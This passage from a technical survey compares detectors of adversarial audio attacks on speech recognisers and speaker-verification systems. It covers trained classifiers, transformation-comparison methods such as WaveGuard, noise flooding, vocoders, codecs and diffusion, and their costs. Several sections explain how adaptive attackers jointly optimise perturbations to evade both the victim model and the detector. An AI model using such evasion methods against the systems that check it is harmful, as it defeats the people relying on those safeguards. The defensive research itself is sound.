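Quieter perturbations were harder to detect but did less damage. An attack counted as successful if the transcript's word error rate reached at least 30% and rose by at least 20 percentage points. The 20 dB row is the most worrying because more than a quarter of the attacks still worked. Despite an AUC of 0.97, catching 95% of attacks meant flagging one in five benign recordings. Across both models and two attacks, AUC ranged from 0.78 to 1.00, and the false positive rate when catching 95% of attacks ranged from 0% to 69%. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model, attack and signal-to-noise ratio,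 so these results apply only to known attacks.

Chen, Kim and colleagues studied one attack on an audio language model and found that a classifier trained on the sound itself performed as well as one trained on the model's internal activations. A classifier could also recognise perturbations of sizes absent from its training data, but it detected the type of perturbation whether or not the attack had worked.

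A different approach is to train on benign speech alone. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* that classifiers trained on labelled attacks tend to overfit to the methods they know, and that nobody can list every possible attack. Their detector uses one-class classification to protect systems that verify a speaker's identity. A network turns each benign recording into a point, and training fits these points into as small a sphere as possible. The detector flags any recording whose point falls outside the sphere.

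The main difficulty is then unfamiliar benign sound rather than unfamiliar attacks. A basic version of the detector, trained on audiobooks, wrongly flagged 8.0% of other audiobook recordings but 65.7% of YouTube recordings, which have background noise and sometimes several speakers. Wang and colleagues improved it by giving each layer of wav2vec 2.0 its own sphere. They also added benign YouTube recordings to the training data to bring the two kinds of speech closer together. The false positive rate fell to 2.6% for audiobooks and 19.9% for YouTube. The improved detector missed 11.2% of attacks and had an AUC of 0.95.

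These figures come from an unusually large collection that includes about 630,000 adversarial recordings made by attacking four speaker-verification models. About 93% of them had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on a phone, whereas the benign recordings came directly from existing speech collections. A one-class detector flags anything unlike its training data, so some of its success may come from recognising playback instead of perturbations. Wang and colleagues also did not test an ordinary two-class detector on the same data, so the size of the one-class detector's advantage is unknown.

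### Attackers who know the detector

Samizade and colleagues, Nielsen and Tan, Wang and colleagues, and Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, so their results apply only to attackers who are unaware of the detector. *WaveGuard* (2021) acknowledges this limitation for a different kind of detector.

A trained detector is an inviting target because it is usually a neural network too. An attacker with its parameters can calculate how a small change in each sample would affect its score, just as with the victim model. The attack can then combine both aims by looking for a perturbation δ that minimises

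L(x + δ) + c·D(x + δ), with max |δ| ≤ ε

Here L measures how far the victim model's output is from the attacker's target, D is the detector's score for "adversarial", and c sets the balance between the two. The cepstral features are not a major obstacle to the attacker, because a small change in the waveform changes them in a predictable way. An attacker without the detector's parameters could train a similar detector and hope that recordings that pass it also pass the original. Samizade and colleagues published their data and code, which would make this easier.

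Evading a detector may still make an attack less effective. The simplest way to evade one is to make the perturbation smaller, but *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) found that this also lowers the attack success rate, and notes that very small perturbations may not survive a defence that adds noise to the sound. Chen, Wang and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in 2026 with audio language models, where a more cautious attack escaped detection more often but succeeded somewhat less. With a trained detector of cepstral features, the loss of effectiveness depends on how much the sounds that fool the victim model overlap with those that the detector accepts. The accuracies of 98% and 99% from 2019 don't measure that overlap, because no attacker in those tests was trying to evade the detector.

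## Can a detector find attacks by altering the sound and comparing results?

Comparison detectors alter a sound and check whether the victim model's output changes. They rely on adversarial perturbations being fragile. An attacker tunes the perturbation to one recording and keeps it small, so a slight change to the sound can undo its effect. The same change usually leaves benign speech clear enough to recognise.

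*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared random noise with tuned perturbations on 1,000 audiobook recordings. When the change in each sample was limited to 0.1% of full amplitude, Whisper's word error rate was 5.25% on clean speech, 5.21% with random noise and 38.5% with a tuned perturbation. With a limit of 0.5%, the rates were 5.5% for noise and 76.8% for the tuned perturbation. A detector can therefore disturb benign speech noticeably without changing its transcript much.

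### WaveGuard's five transformations

*WaveGuard* applies this principle to speech recognisers. If x is the recording, g a transformation and C the recogniser, the detector flags x when

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where d measures the difference between the two transcripts and t is the threshold. The study tried five transformations:

- Down-sampling reduces the recording from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second and then interpolates back to 16,000. This removes everything above 3,000 Hz.
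- Quantisation rounds each sample to one of 64 levels. On the 16-bit scale, which runs from −32,768 to 32,767, the levels are about 1,024 apart, much further than most perturbations move a sample.
- Filtering weakens the lowest and highest frequencies. It computes the average frequency of each frame's spectrum and takes the median over all frames. If the median is 1,000 Hz, the filters weaken everything below 100 Hz and above 1,500 Hz.
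- Linear predictive coding describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 samples before it, plus a remainder. The weights capture the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract. The detector keeps the weights, replaces the remainder with random noise and computes the sound again.
- Mel extraction and inversion converts the recording to a Mel spectrogram with 80 bands and rebuilds a waveform from it.

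Converting a Mel spectrogram back into sound takes several steps because computing the spectrogram discards information. The detector first undoes the logarithm, then estimates the full spectrum from the 80 band values, although many different spectra would give the same values. The phase is also missing, so an algorithm such as Griffin-Lim starts from an initial estimate and improves it by repeatedly converting the spectrum to sound and back. A final inverse Fourier transform produces the waveform.

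The rebuilt speech remains intelligible but differs from the original in fine detail. Errors in the estimated spectrum and phase were large enough to change the features that the recogniser extracted from the rebuilt sound, even though an attack on Mel features might be expected to survive because many recognisers use them.

### How different two transcripts must be

WaveGuard measures the difference with the character error rate:

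character error rate = edit distance / length of the longer transcript

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one transcript into another. In one example from the study, the DeepSpeech recogniser transcribed an altered recording as "browse to evil dot com" before filtering and "srown to withe cot gom" afterwards. The edit distance between these transcripts is 10, and each has 22 characters including spaces, so the character error rate is 10/22, or 0.45. This is above the filtering threshold of 0.32, so the detector flags the recording. The benign version gave the same transcript before and after filtering, so its error rate was 0.

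A different attack, designed to survive playback in a room, made Google's Lingvo recogniser output "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After quantisation, the output was "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". The two transcripts differ by six character edits, and the longer one has 43 characters, so the rate is 0.14. The detector misses this attack because the rate is below Lingvo's quantisation threshold of 0.26.

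The researchers set the thresholds using 50 benign recordings and adversarial versions of them, separate from the test recordings. For each transformation and recogniser, they chose the value that gave the highest accuracy. For Mel inversion this was 0.33 with DeepSpeech and 0.31 with Lingvo, so the detector flags a recording when roughly a third of the characters change. The detector needs no training, but setting its thresholds this way requires examples of attacks.

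### Accuracy against unaware attackers

The main test used 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and 100 altered versions for each of four attacks. Three were targeted: Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, and a "hidden" and a "room-proof" attack on Lingvo. The hidden attack uses a model of hearing to let speech mask the perturbation. The fourth, a "universal" attack, adds the same perturbation to any speech to garble its transcript. The detection accuracies were:

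| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Hidden | Room-proof | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The AUCs were at least 0.99 for the first two attacks, 0.93 to 1.00 for the room-proof attack and 0.91 to 0.97 for the universal attack, for which Mel inversion had the highest AUC. The universal attack is harder to detect because it distorts the original transcript instead of replacing it with a different sentence, so there is less for the transformation to undo.

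The test used only 100 benign recordings, too few to establish a very low false positive rate. It does show that even crude transformations expose targeted attacks when the attacker has not prepared for them.

### Attackers who prepare for the transformation

An adaptive attacker has to make the recogniser output the target sentence both before and after the transformation. WaveGuard's researchers simulated this by looking for a perturbation δ that minimises

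L(x + δ) + L(g(x + δ)), with max |δ| ≤ ε

where L again measures how far the transcript is from the target. They started with an ε of 500 on the 16-bit scale, or about 1.5% of full amplitude, and lowered the limit by a fifth whenever the attack succeeded. For Mel inversion and linear predictive coding they also tried higher limits. In the table below, loudness compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech:

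| Transformation | Starting limit | Average largest change | Relative loudness | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | −45 dB | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | −44 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −37 dB | 0.11 |
| Down-sampling | 500 | 342 | −33 dB | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 500 | −29 dB | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1,000 | 1,000 | −24 dB | 0.77 |
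| Linear predictive coding | 4,000 | 2,167 | −17 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −24 dB | 0.92 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,479 | −15 dB | 0.48 |

Filtering, quantisation and down-sampling failed completely. An AUC below 0.5 means the adversarial transcripts were usually more stable than the benign ones. Bypassing the filter raised the average maximum perturbation only from 81 to 92.

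Mel inversion withstood much larger changes to the audio. The detector became no better than chance only when the largest change averaged 2,479 (2,461 in the study's table of results), about 30 times the change needed without a defence. For comparison, background noise in a quiet room is about −31 dB relative to a person talking, according to the study. A perturbation at −15 dB is clearly audible, although a listener might still mistake it for a bad recording.

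Even at the lower limits, the detector succeeded partly because the attacker's task was hard. With a limit of 500, only 34% of the attacks on the Mel-based detector produced the exact target sentence before the transformation, and none did so afterwards. Making an ordinary attack louder didn't help the attacker either. When the researchers scaled up perturbations designed for the undefended recogniser to as much as 8,000, the Mel-based detector was still at least 97% accurate.

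The figure of 2,479 is the perturbation that one attack needed, and a better attack might need less, as the tests of linear predictive coding illustrate. The researchers first used a common shortcut that calculates how to adjust the perturbation as if the transformation left the sound unchanged. The detector stayed 100% accurate even with a limit of 16,000. When the researchers calculated the transformation's effect properly, they defeated the detector at 2,167.

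### Comparing partial transcripts

An earlier detector, described by Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, shortens the recording instead of transforming it. It transcribes the first part of the recording, such as the first half, and compares the result with the same portion of the full transcript. The two should be similar for ordinary speech, but a perturbation optimised over the whole recording may no longer produce the beginning of the target sentence when the second half is missing.

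Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, the partial-transcript check had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on audiobook recordings. Yang and colleagues also tried to recover the correct transcript by quantising, smoothing or down-sampling the sound, or by rebuilding it with a neural network. They found these methods easy to bypass, but concluded that the partial-transcript check resisted adaptive attackers.

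Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) doubted this conclusion in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Yang and colleagues' attack had sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. An attacker with no limit could drown out the original speech entirely, so these failures suggested a fault in the attack rather than a strong defence.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore built their own version of the attack. They optimised the full recording to give the target sentence and, simultaneously, its first quarter, half and three quarters to give the matching beginnings of that sentence. The attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time, which was to be expected because they set no fixed limit on the perturbation. The median largest change rose only from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, which is more damaging to the detector because it means that evading the check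 took only slightly larger changes to the audio.

### Voting and noise flooding

A single transformation can miss attacks that another one exposes. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) combined four kinds of audio compression (MP3, AAC, Opus and Speex), a band-pass filter, and a method that lengthens the sound by 1% and shifts it between stereo channels. They used the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues to attack a classifier of single spoken commands. Each transformation counts as a vote for "adversarial" if it changes the predicted word.

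Speex, a compression format designed for speech, was the best single method. It caught 88.5% of attacks, and 93.7% of the recordings it flagged were adversarial. The band-pass filter caught only 40.6% of attacks. Flagging every recording that received at least two of six votes caught 91.2%, with a reported precision of 93.5%. Since half the test set was adversarial, this implies a false positive rate of about 6%.

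The perturbations that the vote missed tended to be at lower frequencies, where a transformation can't remove them without also damaging the speech. The false alarms were mostly recordings that were already hard to classify. The classifier recognised only 40.4% of the benign recordings that the vote wrongly flagged, compared with 92.7% of those that passed. An unclear voice can therefore make the output unstable, just as an attack can, so speakers whose speech the classifier already recognises poorly would probably face the most false alarms.

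Noise flooding scores a recording by how much random noise it takes to change the predicted word, rather than by a yes-or-no vote. In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) increase the noise's maximum amplitude in steps of 50 until the prediction changes, and use that amplitude as the score. Adversarial recordings usually need less noise than benign ones, so the detector flags scores below a threshold learned from examples. For instance, if the threshold is 400, it classifies a recording with a score of 150 as adversarial and one with a score of 900 as benign.

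The researchers tested noise across the whole spectrum and in four separate bands:

| Noise band | Share of flagged recordings that were attacks | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| All frequencies | 89.8% | 93.1% |
| 0–2,000 Hz | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| 2,000–4,000 Hz | 88.3% | 92.5% |
| 4,000–6,000 Hz | 86.3% | 92.5% |
| 6,000–8,000 Hz | 82.0% | 91.5% |

Noise flooding worked best with low-frequency noise, whereas Nielsen and Tan's trained detectors did better with more detail at high frequencies. A trained detector detects the perturbation itself, which is easier to pick out at high frequencies, where speech is weak. Noise flooding tests how easily noise changes the model's output, and most of the information in speech is at low frequencies.

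A classifier that combined all five scores caught 93.5% of attacks with 91.8% precision. On the test set of 856 adversarial and 900 benign recordings, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 8%. Rajaratnam and Kalita did not test an adaptive attacker and warn that one might bypass the combination.

### A retest on newer recognisers

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, retested noise flooding and the partial-transcript check on seven recognisers of full sentences in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. For each recogniser and attack, they used 100 benign and 100 adversarial recordings. The average AUCs on clean speech were:

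| Attack | Noise flooding | Partial transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (targeted) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hidden by a model of hearing (targeted) | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gradient-based (non-targeted) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Removal of selected frequencies (non-targeted) | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Genetic algorithm (non-targeted) | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Both methods worked well on newer recognisers and other languages when the attack was targeted. They did much worse on non-targeted attacks, as WaveGuard had with the universal perturbation. The researchers looked for thresholds that caught at least half of the non-targeted attacks while flagging at most 1% of benign speech. This was often impossible, and the thresholds they had to use flagged an average of 44% of benign recordings with noise flooding and 52% with partial transcripts.

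The genetic attack was the hardest to detect but did the least damage, changing 18% to 44% of the words on average.

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher's detector examines the recogniser's output probabilities instead of altering the sound. Adaptive attacks defeated it but needed much louder perturbations. Comparing transcripts before and after noise filtering then identified these attacks with an average accuracy of about 88% to 97%, depending on which version of the detector the attack had targeted. However, the attacks were not designed to evade this second check, and WaveGuard's results suggest that simple filters fail against attacks designed to evade them.

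### Rebuilding speech with a vocoder

A system that verifies a speaker's identity produces no transcript to compare. It gives a similarity score s between a new recording and a stored sample of the claimed speaker's voice. Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, rebuild the new recording, compute its score s′ and flag it when

|s − s′| > t

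The detector converts the recording to a Mel spectrogram and rebuilds the audio with a neural vocoder, a network trained on real speech to turn spectrograms into waveforms. Griffin-Lim does the same conversion with a fixed procedure. Because of its training, the vocoder distorts genuine speech less than Griffin-Lim does, so the speech's score stays closer to its original value.

A detector can catch an attack even if rebuilding the sound removes only part of it. Suppose an impostor's recording scores 0.2, the attack raises this to 0.8, and rebuilding lowers it to 0.5. If the system accepts scores above 0.4, it would still accept the rebuilt recording. But rebuilding has moved the score by 0.3, which reveals the attack if the scores of genuine recordings rarely move by more than 0.1.

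The experiments showed the same effect. Wu and colleagues used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. With perturbations limited to 10 units per sample, an attack raised this rate from 2.9% to 90.6%. Rebuilding the sound lowered it only to 52.2%, which is still useless for security. However, the change in score between the original and rebuilt sound identified 94.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

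Unlike WaveGuard, this detector needs no examples of attacks to set its threshold. The operator chooses a false positive rate and sets the threshold based on how much the scores of genuine recordings change. The test used 37,720 pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1, a collection of interviews. With a vocoder trained on a different collection in six languages, the detector caught 88.8% of attacks instead of 94.8% in the same setting, so the method does not need a vocoder trained on similar recordings.

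### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses sound by using an encoder to turn it into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers, then replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Further codebooks can store what the earlier ones missed. A decoder turns the entries back into sound. The codec has to discard some detail, which may include a faint perturbation.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, used the same score rule and attack as Wu and colleagues but rebuilt the sound with 15 versions of six codecs. The best was a 16 kHz version of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC). These are the shares of attacks caught, for perturbations limited to 5, 10 or 15 units per sample:

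| Rebuilding method | False positive rate | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffin-Lim from Mel | 1% | 56.1% | 75.0% | 82.3% |
| Neural vocoder | 1% | 81.6% | 94.8% | 97.6% |
| DAC codec | 1% | 91.0% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Griffin-Lim from Mel | 0.1% | 41.0% | 59.7% | 66.0% |
| Neural vocoder | 0.1% | 68.6% | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| DAC codec | 0.1% | 83.3% | 95.2% | 98.3% |

DAC's advantage is largest for the faintest perturbations and the strictest false positive rate, but it still misses about one in six attacks in that setting.

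EnCodec was the worst of the 15, catching only 31.8% of attacks with a limit of 10 and a false positive rate of 1%. Genuine recordings' scores changed so much that they overlapped with those of adversarial recordings. But this version of EnCodec stored only 1.5 kilobits a second with two codebooks, while the best version of DAC stored 6 kilobits with 12. In a separate comparison, with a limit of 15, Chen, Du and colleagues list an EnCodec-based detector at 95.9%. The degree of compression probably matters more than the choice of codec, because too little compression preserves the perturbation and too much changes genuine speech.

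Neither of these studies of speaker verification tested an adaptive attacker. Prescott and colleagues did, but they used codecs to remove perturbations before speech recognition, not to detect them. Against an attacker unaware of the codec, codecs reduced Whisper's word error rate from 38.5% to between 8.9% and 11.1%, and a moderate number of codebooks worked best. That advantage largely disappeared when the attack accounted for how the codec selects codebook entries. A weaker adaptive attack, which used the same shortcut that had failed against WaveGuard's linear predictive coding, made the codecs look more robust than they were. Codec-based detectors need testing against the stronger kind of attack before anyone can rely on them.

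### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing the noise in many small steps. To rebuild a recording, a detector first adds some noise to cover the perturbation and then has the model remove it. After n noise steps, the recording x becomes

√ā · x + √(1 − ā) · noise

where ā starts near 1 and shrinks with each step.

Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, used two of their model's 200 steps. Their noise schedule then gives a 1 − ā of about 0.0003. If the samples lie between −1 and 1, the noise is typically √0.0003, or about 1.7% of full amplitude. The largest change in an ordinary attack on DeepSpeech is 81 on the 16-bit scale, or about 0.25% of full amplitude, so the noise easily covers it.

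Two steps reduced the attack success rate to zero, from between 71% and 94% depending on sentence length. They also lowered the character accuracy (1 minus the character error rate) of DeepSpeech's transcripts of benign speech, from 86% to 65% for the longest sentences.

The same damage limits detection. Kühne and colleagues transcribe the recording before and after rebuilding it, and flag it if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds 0.57. They used 900 benign and 900 adversarial sentences, a tenth of them to choose the settings and the rest for testing. The detector caught 94% to 98% of attacks but wrongly flagged 19% to 24% of benign sentences, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.92. WaveGuard's Mel inversion made no errors on the same type of attack and recogniser, although it was tested on far fewer recordings. A more advanced way of rebuilding sound does not necessarily make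 detection more accurate.

### The masked-Mel detector MDD

The Mask Diffusion Detector (MDD) is designed to limit this damage by giving the diffusion model more information. In *MDD*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) hide random square patches of a Mel spectrogram, add noise, and train the model to fill in the patches and remove the noise. The model also receives a transcript of the speech from Whisper, which helps it restore the right sounds. A vocoder turns the result into a waveform, and the detector applies Wu and colleagues' score rule. Training uses only clean speech.

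The test attacked a speaker-verification system with 1,000 altered recordings from VoxCeleb1. These were the shares of attacks caught, by the proportion of the spectrogram hidden:

| False positive rate | Nothing hidden | 10% hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.2% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 80.4% | 55.4% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 94.0% | 76.3% | 47.6% |

Hiding 10% gave the best result, but it was only about two percentage points better than hiding nothing, so most of MDD's performance must come from the rest of the method.

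Bai and colleagues report that MDD clearly outperformed neural codecs that they had retrained on MDD's own small training set. One of these codecs, DAC, caught only 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. In tests by Chen, Du and colleagues, a version of DAC with its original large-scale training caught 99.0% at the same false positive rate, with a perturbation limit of 10. The two studies used different victim models and attacks, so this does not prove that DAC is better. However, MDD's lead holds when the codecs have the same training data, not against the codecs an operator would normally download.

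MDD needs a second model, Whisper, to transcribe the suspicious recording. An attacker might try to fool Whisper as well, and the study includes no adaptive attack. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, lists two further weaknesses. The rebuilt speech is often too distorted for the system to use in place of the original, and the best threshold may change with the victim model or the type of recording. The same paper reports that most of the protection from another diffusion method came from the noise it added, not from the slower process of removing it.

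### What the detectors need from the victim model

None of these detectors needs the victim model's parameters, but they do need to see enough of its output:

| Detector | Output it compares | How it sets the threshold | Main weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGuard | Transcripts | Benign and adversarial examples | Non-targeted attacks; loud adaptive attacks |
| Partial transcripts | Transcripts | Benign and adversarial examples | Adaptive attacks that are barely louder |
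| Voting | Predicted words | Fixed, or learned from examples | Low-frequency perturbations; unclear benign speech |
| Noise flooding | Predicted words | Benign and adversarial examples | Non-targeted attacks on sentences |
| Vocoder or codec | Similarity scores | Genuine speech only | Very faint perturbations |
| Diffusion (Kühne and colleagues) | Transcripts | Benign and adversarial examples | About a fifth of benign speech flagged |
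| MDD | Similarity scores | Genuine speech only | Distorted output; threshold may shift |

The vocoder, codec and MDD detectors need the similarity score, so they can't work with a commercial service that only returns whether it accepts or rejects a speaker. Comparing the decisions alone would miss, for example, an impostor whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the sound is altered but stays above the acceptance threshold.

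An operator who sets the threshold on genuine speech doesn't have to guess which attacks will come, but the chosen false positive rate holds only for similar speech. If the operator uses studio recordings and users call from cheap phones, the scores for their speech may change more when the detector rebuilds the sound, causing more false alarms.

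## How much computation do the detectors need?

A small trained detector that examines the signal adds well under 1% to the computation of a modern speech recogniser. The common objection that examining the signal takes too much computation is fair for some comparison detectors. Bai and colleagues describe some of the detectors that preceded MDD as too demanding for real-time use, and Pizarro and colleagues say that noise flooding takes a lot of computation.

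### Counting a trained detector's operations

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies an input by a learned weight and adds the result to a running total. Nielsen and Tan describe their detector's layers in enough detail to count the multiply-adds. The detector's input is a 512-millisecond block of sound, represented as 31 frames of 20 cepstral features each.

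A 2 × 2 filter fits into a 31 × 20 array in 30 × 19 positions. The first layer has 64 such filters, and each value it produces takes four multiplications. Pooling then keeps the largest of every three neighbouring coefficients, which shrinks the array to 30 × 6. In the next two layers, each filter covers a 2 × 2 patch in all 64 outputs of the previous layer, so each value takes 4 × 64 = 256 multiplications. A last pooling step leaves 14 × 2 × 32 = 896 values as input to the layer of 128 units.

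| Layer | Values produced | Multiply-adds per value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 30 × 19 × 64 = 36,480 | 4 | 145,920 |
| Second convolution | 29 × 5 × 64 = 9,280 | 256 | 2,375,680 |
| Third convolution | 28 × 4 × 32 = 3,584 | 256 | 917,504 |
| Layer of 128 units | 128 | 896 | 114,688 |
| Output | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| Whole network | | | 3,553,920 |

The network needs about 3.6 million multiply-adds per block, or 6.9 million per second of sound. Computing the cepstral features adds roughly 0.3 million multiplications per block, mostly for the Fourier transforms. The network has about 140,000 weights, which occupy less than 0.6 megabytes at 32 bits each.

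A speech recogniser is far larger. The basic version of wav2vec 2.0, which can serve as the main part of a recogniser, has 12 layers that represent each frame as 768 numbers. A standard layer of this type has about 12 × 768² weights, or 7.1 million, and uses each of them once per frame. At 50 frames a second, the total is

12 layers × 7.1 million × 50 ≈ 4.2 billion multiply-adds per second of sound

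This is about 600 times the detector's total. The encoder of Whisper's large version has 32 layers of 1,280 numbers and the same frame rate, so it needs about 31 billion, or 4,500 times the detector's total. Both figures are underestimates because they omit the first convolutional layers, the comparisons between frames and, for Whisper, the decoder that writes the text.

Running times may differ by much less than these ratios. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), a study of attacks on live speech, timed wav2vec 2.0 on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. A pass took under 7 milliseconds on average and varied little across the four recording lengths, because most of that time was the fixed overhead of starting a calculation on the GPU. A network 600 times smaller would have a similar overhead. The operation count is a better guide to running time on a phone's processor, or on a server that handles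 many recordings at once.

The amount of computation also depends on how the detector handles recordings of different lengths. With the padded input that Samizade and colleagues used, the network needs more than 200 million multiply-adds even for a one-second command. Nielsen and Tan use nearly the same network but divide the recording into fixed blocks, so a one-second command takes two blocks and about 7 million multiply-adds. They adopted fixed blocks partly because padding wastes computation and makes the size of the network depend on the longest recording in the data set.

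Newer trained detectors that take their features from wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM lose most of this advantage because they need a full pass through a large speech model. They avoid this extra pass only if the victim model already uses the same speech model and the detector can reuse its internal representations.

### How often comparison detectors run the victim model

A comparison detector's cost depends mainly on how many times it runs the victim model. The counts below include the pass that the victim model would make anyway:

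| Detector | Passes | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| WaveGuard | 2 | One transformation |
| Partial transcripts | 1 full and 1 partial | None |
| Vote of six transformations | 7 | Six transformations |
| Noise flooding, one band | 1 plus one for each noise level tried | Random noise |
| Noise flooding, five bands combined | 1 plus the passes for all five bands | Random noise |
| Vocoder or codec | 2 | Rebuilding the sound once |
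| MDD | 2 | Transcript, text encoder, diffusion model and vocoder |

Other detectors run the same sound through several recognisers and compare the results, instead of comparing different versions of the sound. Li and colleagues list one called MVP-EARS. Each extra recogniser needs another pass over the audio and more memory.

*WaveGuard* gives average times on an Intel Xeon processor. DeepSpeech took 2.54 seconds to transcribe a recording, and Lingvo took 4.21 seconds. The total for DeepSpeech depends on whether the two passes run one after the other or in parallel:

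| Transformation | Time for the transformation | Total, passes in sequence | Total, passes in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 2.54 s | 2.54 s |
| Quantisation | 0.001 s | 5.08 s | 2.54 s |
| Filtering | 0.035 s | 5.12 s | 2.58 s |
| Down-sampling | 0.148 s | 5.23 s | 2.69 s |
| Mel inversion | 0.569 s | 5.65 s | 3.11 s |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.781 s | 5.86 s | 3.32 s |

The totals assume that two parallel passes each run as fast as one alone. Under that assumption, Mel inversion makes the user wait 22% longer than without a detector, but it more than doubles the computation the operator has to run. The two slowest transformations also resisted adaptive attackers the longest.

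Noise flooding needs many more passes. With the steps of 50 that Rajaratnam and Kalita use, a recording with a score of 900 takes 18 passes after the first, while one with a score of 150 takes three. Harmless recordings usually score higher, so they take the most passes to check, and they probably make up most of what a service receives. An operator using a single band and a threshold of 400 could stop after seven noisy passes, because the score can then no longer fall below the threshold. The more accurate version combines the actual scores from five bands, so it has to complete all five searches. A larger step would require fewer passes but make the scores less precise.

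Rajaratnam and Kalita did not time their method, noise flooding, but Pizarro and colleagues timed it in 2026 on a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0. It took an average of 7.36 seconds per recording on an Nvidia A40 GPU. The detector developed by Pizarro and colleagues ran the same recogniser three times in 0.08 seconds. At that rate, the recogniser could run about 275 times in 7.36 seconds.

### Rebuilding the sound

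Rebuilding the audio can take more computation than running the victim model. In MDD, the small version of Whisper and the model that encodes its transcript together have more than 600 million parameters, not counting the diffusion model and the vocoder. The speaker-verification model they help protect is of a type that usually has about 6 million. Bai and colleagues call MDD lightweight but don't report its running times or how many of the 1,000 steps in its noise schedule it runs for each recording.

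Diffusion is slow because each step is a full pass through a network. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which uses diffusion to purify a waveform before classification. On clips of about one second, the classifier alone took 0.10 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090. One diffusion step raised this to 0.55 seconds and ten steps to 2.68 seconds. With three or more steps, processing took longer than the clip lasted.

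Three years later, Bai and colleagues timed AudioPure on the same type of GPU as part of a speaker-verification system and got much lower figures:

| Diffusion steps | Time per one-second clip, 2023 | Time per second of sound, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 s | 0.078 s |
| 2 | 0.79 s | 0.133 s |
| 3 | 1.02 s | 0.212 s |

Both sets of figures include running the victim model. Faster software and longer recordings, which spread any fixed overhead over more sound, may each explain part of the difference. Published times evidently depend on the implementation as well as the method, so comparing times from different papers can be misleading.

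The 2026 study also tested one-step AudioPure without the slow stage that removes the noise. This cut the processing time from 0.078 to 0.007 seconds per second of sound, and the equal error rate under attack rose only from 3.85% to 4.05%. Without any defence, the rate was 69.35%. The researchers therefore trained a network to predict helpful noise in a single pass. On a faster GPU, an Nvidia L40S, their method took 0.014 seconds per second of sound, against 0.050 for one-step AudioPure. A version of AudioPure that chooses the amount of noise for each recording took 1.085 seconds, so it could not keep up with live speech. These methods are all purifiers, but a comparison detector could use any of them.

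### The cost of making attacks for training

A trained detector is cheap to run, but someone first has to make the attacks it learns from. In 2019 Samizade and colleagues used a machine with four Nvidia GTX TITAN GPUs. An attack on one second of audio took about 40 seconds with the black-box method and about 4 minutes with the white-box method. At that rate, their data sets would have taken

white-box: 900 × 4 minutes = 60 hours

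black-box: 1,800 × 40 seconds = 20 hours

The true white-box total was probably higher, because two thirds of the source recordings were between 3 and 7 seconds long. The operator must repeat this kind of computation to cover another attack method or a new victim model.

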